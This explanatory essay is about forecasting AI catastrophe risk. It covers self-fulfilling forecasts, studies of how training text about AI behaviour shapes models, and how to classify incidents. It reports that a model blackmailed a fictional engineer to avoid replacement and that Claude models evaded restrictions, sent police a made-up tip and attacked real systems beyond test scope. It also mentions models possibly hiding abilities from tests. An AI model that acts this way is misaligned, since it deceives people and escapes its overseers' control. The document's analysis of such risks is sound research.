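- A *stable* forecast has the smallest expected error in the world that results from publishing it. No other number would do better in that same world.
- An *optimal* forecast has the smallest expected error when each candidate is judged in the world that would result from publishing that candidate.

With squared error, a common way to score probabilities, the expected error after publishing p is

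E(p) = r(p) × (1 − p)² + (1 − r(p)) × p²

For the ministry's mild reaction, the stable forecast is the fixed point, 0.033, with an expected error of about 0.032. The optimal forecast is 0.10, with an expected error of only 0.01, because it frightens people into removing the danger entirely. An analyst who cared only about the score would therefore publish 0.10, about three times the stable forecast.

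Nobody dies when the forecaster exaggerates in that way, but in the bank example the same rule rewards causing the collapse. Publishing 2% has an expected error of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, while publishing 99% has one of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The forecaster scores better by starting the run because a 99% chance of failure is easier to predict than a 2% chance.

A stable forecast can still be a poor one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal forecasts lie close together under certain conditions, including a limit on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. Outside those conditions they can be far apart, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where repeated correction settles on the forecast with the *largest* error by the second measure. Perdomo later showed that a forecast can pass every test of calibration and still explain none of the differences between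 cases. For example, a lender might predict a 50% chance of default for every applicant and charge them all a rate at which half do default. Its forecasts would be right on average but wouldn't help it tell which applicants are more likely to default.

The ministry should therefore aim for a forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, and choose its policies openly by their effects on people. If the analyst gets a bonus for accuracy, the forecast may shape events as a policy would, without anyone having openly chosen it.

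### Warnings that look like false alarms

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that a forecast about the spread of a disease can prompt drastic public health measures and then appear in hindsight to have been wrong. The same could happen with AI. Suppose the ministry's warning was right, and precautions cut the danger of a million-death event before 2036 from 5% to 2.5%. A critic thinks the danger was always only 0.5%. The critic therefore expected no such event with 99.5% confidence, and the ministry with 97.5%. If none occurs, the evidence favours the critic by a ratio of only 1.02 to 1, which is too little to change anyone's mind.

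The steps before the catastrophe provide better evidence. The ministry could count the suspicious orders for laboratory equipment that suppliers blocked after the warning, or compare near misses in countries that acted with those in countries that didn't. The comparison between countries is imperfect because the ones that act may be the ones in most danger.

A successful warning can also weaken the next one. If officials decide the first was a false alarm, each published point might remove only 0.2 points of danger instead of 0.5. The fixed point would then rise from 3.3% to 0.05 / 1.2, or 4.2%, although nothing about AI had changed. If publication set off an arms race, so that each published point added 0.3 points, the fixed point would be 0.05 / 0.7, or 7.1%. Before publishing, the analyst needs at least a view on whether people's reactions will lower the danger or raise it.

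### When AI systems learn from the scenarios

Language models learn from internet text, which includes forecasts of what AI systems will do. The forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argues that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. It cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment that Hu, Wright and colleagues describe in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task by violating its intent.

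Hu and colleagues trained existing models on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, the other said Claude never did it, and neither contained demonstrations of it. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Realistic *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to behave as an assistant, removed most of the worst effects and left small traces of others.

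Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) went further and trained small models from scratch, changing only what the training text said about AI. They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to avoid a shutdown. They had written extra training documents to match some of these situations but not others. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

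| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% of documents on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% of documents on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% is hard to distinguish from confusion. There was no rise on the other questions. The drop after removing discussion of AI is more worrying, but Tice and colleagues note that this model probably knew little about such dilemmas.

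After identical post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model given extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to train away later. They acknowledge that the models were far behind the best available, that they couldn't afford to repeat the training runs, and that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world.

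OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested whether the effect survives in a more capable model. Researchers trained copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on either Tice and colleagues' good documents or their bad ones, then trained them in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the original questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, the two did about equally well on most tests, and neither did worse than a copy trained without the documents. When the models worked as agents, all three had indistinguishable average scores. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, and acknowledges that more or different documents might have worked.

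Anthropic had better results with a different training mixture. It had earlier found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories of AI characters behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through further training. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorised the answer.

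According to Euronews (2026), Anthropic believes the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil". The experiment is consistent with that, but a successful remedy doesn't prove what caused the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues mainly blame gaps in Claude's safety training, which they think let it fall back on what it had learned from stories. Another remedy, a small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, cut misbehaviour in a related set of tests from 22% to about 1%.

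The effect of training a model on documents can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model learned from 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) that dispatchers of trading ships should follow a charter instead of maximising profit. It was then trained on cases where both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the training cases with ones that favoured profit cut that to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter in conversation. Harmful aims learned from documents may be just as easy to override.

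In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project defends publishing scenarios, arguing that post-training matters more than internet text, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that developers can remove harmful texts from their training data if those texts turn out to matter. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems escape human control. Tice and colleagues based one of their test questions on a passage from it.

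The argument about size is convincing for the ministry's list. A 50,000-word report contains perhaps 70,000 tokens. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of AI behaving badly, nearly 80,000 times as much, and found a small effect on some questions and none on others. A scenario could have more influence if thousands of websites copied and discussed it. A text with practical details could too. Tice and colleagues single out descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which might help a model work out when someone is watching. The ministry can publish the scenario without those details.

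### When AI systems make the forecasts

AI models also estimate the risks of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses them because few people are experts in both AI and the danger being assessed. It first compares the models' answers with those of human experts. Jackson and colleagues describe recent work with simulated experts whose estimates correlated highly with those of human experts. In a study of cyberattacks, the estimates were coherent and plausible in direction.

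A high correlation doesn't show that the numbers are right. A model that always gave a tenth of the true probability would rank every danger correctly but still lead a country to take the dangers far too lightly. Other research that Jackson and colleagues cite found that models are biased towards well-documented situations, that their estimates differ from one another, and that these estimates are hard to check without known outcomes. Human experts also disagree widely on AI risk, so matching their estimates is limited evidence of accuracy.

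Using AI models to assess AI is circular, and the problem gets worse once forecasts enter training data. If the ministry publishes a forecast of 5% and next year's model is trained on the report, the model may answer "about 5%" because that number was in its training data, and the agreement would look like confirmation. Asking more models helps little if they were trained on the same text. If the errors of ten models have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging those of about 1.2 independent forecasters (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8)).

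Another problem arises when a developer trains an AI forecaster by scoring its published predictions for accuracy. If people act on those predictions, training favours forecasts that bring about easily predicted outcomes, as in the bank example. This can happen even if the system has no plan or wish to influence anyone.

These are reasons to limit the role of AI forecasters, but not to exclude them. Jackson and colleagues favour combining them with human oversight and point out that officials may distrust a machine's estimate even when it is accurate. The ministry's analyst could report the models' forecasts separately from the human median, and use models whose training data ends before the ministry's first report, although that data would contain less about current AI.

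### What to publish and what to hold back

The ministry can make its forecasts conditional on a stated policy, using the columns it already has for each way of spending the budget. A forecast of "43 in 1,000 if most of the money goes to supervising developers" doesn't become false when the ministry chooses a different budget. Conditional forecasts take more work and provide less feedback. Four policies and five categories require 20 probabilities instead of five, and the ministry can check only the column for the policy it adopts against events. Conditional forecasts can still influence people outside the ministry, so they solve only part of the problem.

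The analyst should also record the *no-publication estimate*, the 0.05 that would apply if nobody outside the ministry saw the forecast. Later readers can then tell whether a lower published number reflects a safer world or an expected reaction to the forecast. But once the forecast is public, nobody can check what would have happened without it, and a minister could credit any quiet year to the warning. The estimate is of little use unless the analyst records and dates it before publication and keeps the reasons with it.

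Stating the expected reaction lets readers check part of a forecast sooner than its outcome. The report might give a probability of 3.3%, assuming that at least three of the five largest developers will add a specified safeguard within a year. If only one does, readers know that the 3.3% no longer applies. This approach requires estimating how companies will behave as well as how dangerous AI is. Publishing the expected reaction may also change it again, since a company that expects its rivals to add the safeguard may decide not to spend the money itself.

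Some estimates can stay *sealed* until after the event. The analyst deposits them with an outside auditor and publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The auditor opens every file on a fixed date, so nobody can reveal only the successes. Sealing suits estimates of frequent, minor events, such as next year's AI-related power cuts, because scoring needs many outcomes. But people can't protect themselves against a danger they haven't heard about, so the ministry should never seal an urgent warning. A sealed estimate can also still affect the outcome if the officials who set the budget have read it.

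Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop supported sharing general findings widely but giving the detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. This keeps instructions away from attackers and out of training data, but it also means fewer outsiders can notice that a scenario is missing.

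## Testing coverage and deciding with an incomplete list

If the ministry shows its detailed scenarios only to trusted bodies, reviewers there will have to find the gaps that outsiders might have noticed. No test can prove that a list is complete, but reviewers can check whether its categories fit real events and how far it differs from a list made independently. The ministry has to spend its budget even if the list is incomplete, so the analyst also needs to know whether a missing scenario could change the best choice.

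### Sorting real incidents

No AI incident has come close to the ministry's threshold, so a reviewer tests the list with small incidents, asking which category each would belong to if a million people had died. An incident that fits none of the named categories suggests a gap in the list, and one that careful readers could put in two categories suggests a loose definition.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is a good source of awkward cases. Claude models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact.

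One of the forms was a tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and on 18 July it filled in the form on a Philadelphia police site. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the text, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it.

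The ministry counts an event as loss of control if the AI system knew, in a very broad sense of "know", that it was causing harm its developers did not intend. One reviewer might argue that a model that invents a sighting knows it is deceiving somebody. Another might reply that Anthropic's instructions ruled out logins, purchases and anything destructive, but not submitting forms. On that view, the model did its task badly and the case is a malfunction. The definition needs another sentence, such as one saying that deceiving a real person counts as harm even if no instruction forbade it.

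Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that could fit into any of three categories. During tests, Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had put them online. If the models believed they were in a simulation, they made a mistake, and the incidents are malfunctions. If the fault lies with whoever made the configuration error, the incidents belong in the catch-all. But Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm, which looks more like loss of control.

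The incident at AISI is easier to classify, and it belongs under loss of control. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

These cases also show that the analyst's fault tree is missing a cause. Fortune reports that Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The fault tree lists only two causes that might lead a system to act dangerously against its operators' intent: its training gave it a harmful aim, or other AI systems drew it in. A system that works around restrictions to pursue a harmless aim fits neither. The analyst should add this as a third cause and check whether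 the 0.07 for harmful aims already included some of it. The partition doesn't need a new item, because a million deaths caused in this way would still count as loss of control.

All these incidents involve one company's models, and none resembles a terrorist attack. They test the boundary between disobedient and faulty systems much better than they test the category for deliberate use.

### When two people sort the same cases

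A reviewer can measure how often such doubts arise by asking two people to sort the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Neither should have helped write the categories. The table shows an invented result for 100 cases, some real and some made up. The rows are the first person's answers and the columns are the second person's.

| | Deliberate use | Loss of control | Malfunction | Catch-all | Total |
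|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Loss of control | 2 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Malfunction | 0 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Catch-all | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 100 |

The two people agree on 28 + 20 + 12 + 18 = 78 cases. Some of that agreement is luck. If both had kept the same totals but sorted the cases at random, they would have agreed on 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 26% of them. *Cohen's kappa*, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

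κ = (0.78 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.70

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

The pattern of disagreement is more useful than the score. Fourteen of the 22 disagreements are between loss of control and malfunction, the boundary that also caused trouble with the police tip. If a clearer rule settled ten of those 14, the two raters would agree on 88 cases and kappa would rise to about 0.84.

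Kappa can mislead when nearly all the cases belong in one category. If two people each put 90 of 100 cases under malfunction and ten under loss of control, and agree on 90 cases, their kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement. High agreement is also no evidence that the named categories cover every case, since two people can agree that a case belongs in the catch-all. The reviewer should read the 18 cases that both people put in the catch-all, in case several share a cause that deserves its own category.

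### Comparing independent lists

Two teams that work separately can reveal something about what both have missed. Say one team names 40 scenarios and the other 30, with 20 in common, so that together they have 50 different scenarios. The first team found 20 of the second team's 30, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of everything there was to find, its 40 scenarios are two-thirds of 60, and ten scenarios are on neither list:

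total ≈ (first list × second list) / scenarios in common = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count the marked fish in a second catch.

The formula assumes that a scenario found by one team is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. This assumption fails when both teams have read the same reports. Suppose there are 90 scenarios, and 15 are so famous that both teams name them. Of the other 75, the first team finds 25 and the second finds 15, with five in common by chance. The lists again contain 40 and 30 scenarios, with 20 in common, but now 40 scenarios are missing from both lists instead of ten. The same problem arises with two AI models trained on much of the same text.

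Teams with different specialties cause the opposite error. If one team studies epidemics and the other studies power cuts, their lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be too high. The result also depends on who decides whether two differently worded scenarios are the same. A strict reader who accepted only 12 matches would get 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 scenarios, so someone should set the matching rule before anyone calculates the total.

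Anthropic's search for its cybersecurity incidents is a small real example. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth later turned up in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, in which the models also had internet access. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others of similar severity. The first search found three incidents, the wider one found four, and three were found by both, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 and none seem to be missing. This is reassuring about break-ins over the internet. But both searches depended on finding transcripts with internet access, so neither would have found a serious incident that didn't involve it.

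Even when the count is correct, the share of scenarios found can differ from the share of risk covered. For example, two teams might together find 50 of 60 scenarios, or 83%. If the 50 have a combined probability of 0.040 and the missing ten have 0.0001 each, the lists cover 98% of the risk. If just one of the missing scenarios has a probability of 0.040, they cover at most half. Comparing the lists is more useful for deciding whether to search again, because two teams that studied the same question and produced very different lists have probably both missed a lot.

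### Lower bounds, upper bounds and several models

There is no agreed standard for when a set of scenarios is good enough. Jackson and colleagues report that coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have established classifications of attacks, and that loss of control is harder still to cover because there are no past cases to map. The 22 experts at their workshop noted that partial lists tend to give lower bounds on risk, which are more useful for comparing safeguards than for declaring a system safe. Jackson and colleagues want research on how to tell whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound.

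The total from an incomplete list is a lower bound only if the estimates on it aren't too high. The ministry's named categories add up to 0.040. If each estimate were twice the true value, the true figure for those categories would be 0.020. Adding 0.010 for the catch-all would give a true total of 0.030, below the supposed lower bound of 0.040. An analyst should therefore call the total a lower bound only after checking the estimates for exaggeration as well as overlap.

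An upper bound needs an argument that also covers scenarios nobody has listed. This could be an *inability argument*, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* includes among the usual arguments for a model's safety. If a model can't do a certain dangerous thing, then no scenario that depends on the model doing it can happen, even if nobody has thought of that scenario. Such arguments get weaker as models improve, and a model might hide its abilities during a test. They also apply to one system at a time, while the ministry's question covers all systems.

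The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field will probably need several risk models. Checking a risk limit and comparing safeguards require different models, and nobody is sure how best to build either one. Climate scientists and epidemiologists run several models with different assumptions and combine the results, giving more weight to models that seem to predict better. If the models disagree, analysts can find out which assumption causes the difference.

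AI risk analysts can copy only some of this, because they have no past catastrophes to base the weights on. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on a ranking may matter more than agreement on the total. If three models put the chance of a million-death event at 3%, 5% and 12%, and all three rank supervising developers first, the ministry can act without knowing which total is right. This advice is sensible as long as the models don't share a list of scenarios. Models built from the same list would omit the same dangers, and their agreement would make the omission harder to notice.

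### What the EU and AI companies do now

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most capable models, requires signatories to look for risks in two ways. They must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also compile their own list, starting from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A company could find a risk outside the four while compiling its own list, such as a food shortage that begins when thousands of delivery systems interact badly, because the chapter includes interactions with other AI systems as a possible source of risk.

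For each risk, the company must then develop "appropriate" scenarios, in an "appropriate" number and level of detail, but the chapter gives no minimum number and no test of coverage. It does ask for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. It also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been. A company could use this margin to allow for scenarios it had missed.

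Companies must judge whether each separate risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is too. The chapter acknowledges that its five types of risk overlap in some cases, so adding up a figure for each wouldn't give the overall risk. It leaves companies to describe and justify their own method. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises the process as a cycle that companies repeat until every *identified* risk is acceptable. An unidentified danger can delay a release only if the safety margin is large enough to account for it.

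The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the law, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the median for identifying risks was 16%. Most companies concentrated on predefined categories such as cyberattacks and scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the 12 would have scored 47% for identifying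 risks, so companies could close much of the gap without new research.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company that searches widely without promising to do so would still score poorly. The assessment also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The EU chapter requires a version number, a date and an explanation for every change to a company's framework. This record, much like the ministry's numbered lists, makes such weakening easier to spot.

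Some companies go beyond describing their process and argue that a risk is low. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A claim like this needs an upper bound on the risk, because one overlooked pathway could make it false. The report excluded threats in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role, so it covers part of what the ministry calls loss of control but not deliberate use, the ministry's largest category. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months.

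### Does the catch-all change the ministry's choice?

An analyst who can't tell how much is missing from the list can still use a *sensitivity analysis* to find out whether the gap matters, by changing one uncertain number and seeing how the result changes. Jackson and colleagues consider this a promising check on risk models that nobody can test against real catastrophes.

The ministry's analyst uses version 1 of the list, in which the catch-all had a working figure of 0.010 and a range of 0.005 to 0.040. To allow for mistakes in that range, the analyst tries everything from 0.002 to 0.050. Compared with an even split of the budget, the epidemic programme raised the catch-all by 10%, power and water lowered it by 20%, and supervising developers lowered it by 10%. The analyst keeps those percentages and leaves the named categories alone. If the catch-all holds c futures out of 1,000 under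 an even split, the number of futures with a million-death event is

- 40 + c for an even split;
- 37 + 1.1c for epidemics;
- 37 + 0.8c for power and water;
- 34 + 0.9c for supervising developers.

The table gives the results, rounded to whole futures. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Catch-all under an even split | Even split | Epidemics | Power and water | Supervising developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
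| 0.002 | 42 | 39 | 39 | 36 |
| 0.010 | 50 | 48 | 45 | 43 |
| 0.030 | 70 | 70 | 61 | 61 |
| 0.040 | 80 | 81 | 69 | 70 |
| 0.050 | 90 | 92 | 77 | 79 |

Supervising developers is the best choice if the catch-all is below 0.030. At 0.030, power and water is equally good. The analyst's range includes this value, so the choice of programme is not settled.

The programmes swap rank because supervision is a targeted safeguard, which mainly prevents loss of control. Hand-operated valves and spare generators are more general, since they can keep people alive whatever cut off the water or power, including causes that nobody has listed. An analyst who compared the programmes on the named categories alone would get 34 futures for supervision and 37 for power and water, and would leave out the general programme's main advantage. Lower bounds therefore suit comparisons between two targeted safeguards,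 as the workshop thought, but they are biased against general ones.

The 20% reduction from power and water is a guess, as is the size of the catch-all. Half of the original 0.010 belongs to named items and mixtures, such as extortionists who shut down a water supply, and the programme might help only with those. If neither programme prevented any unconceived events, any increase in the catch-all would add the same amount to both totals, so supervision would keep its lead of two futures.

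The lists from two independent teams can give some evidence about this. In the earlier example, ten scenarios appeared only on the second team's list. The first team missed them, so the analyst can use them as stand-ins for events on nobody's list. Engineers and doctors judge how many of the ten each programme would keep below a million deaths. Suppose they say three for power and water and one for supervision. If each programme also prevents 10% of the catch-all's named items and mixtures, power and water matches supervision when the catch-all reaches 0.020 instead of 0.030. Ten scenarios are a small sample, and because somebody thought of them, they may be easier to prepare for than a real surprise.

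At the working estimate of 0.010 for the catch-all, supervision leads by two futures under each of these assumptions, so the analyst recommends spending most of the money on it. The analyst also recommends buying the cheapest valves and generators, and repeating the comparison if a later search raises the estimate to 0.020.
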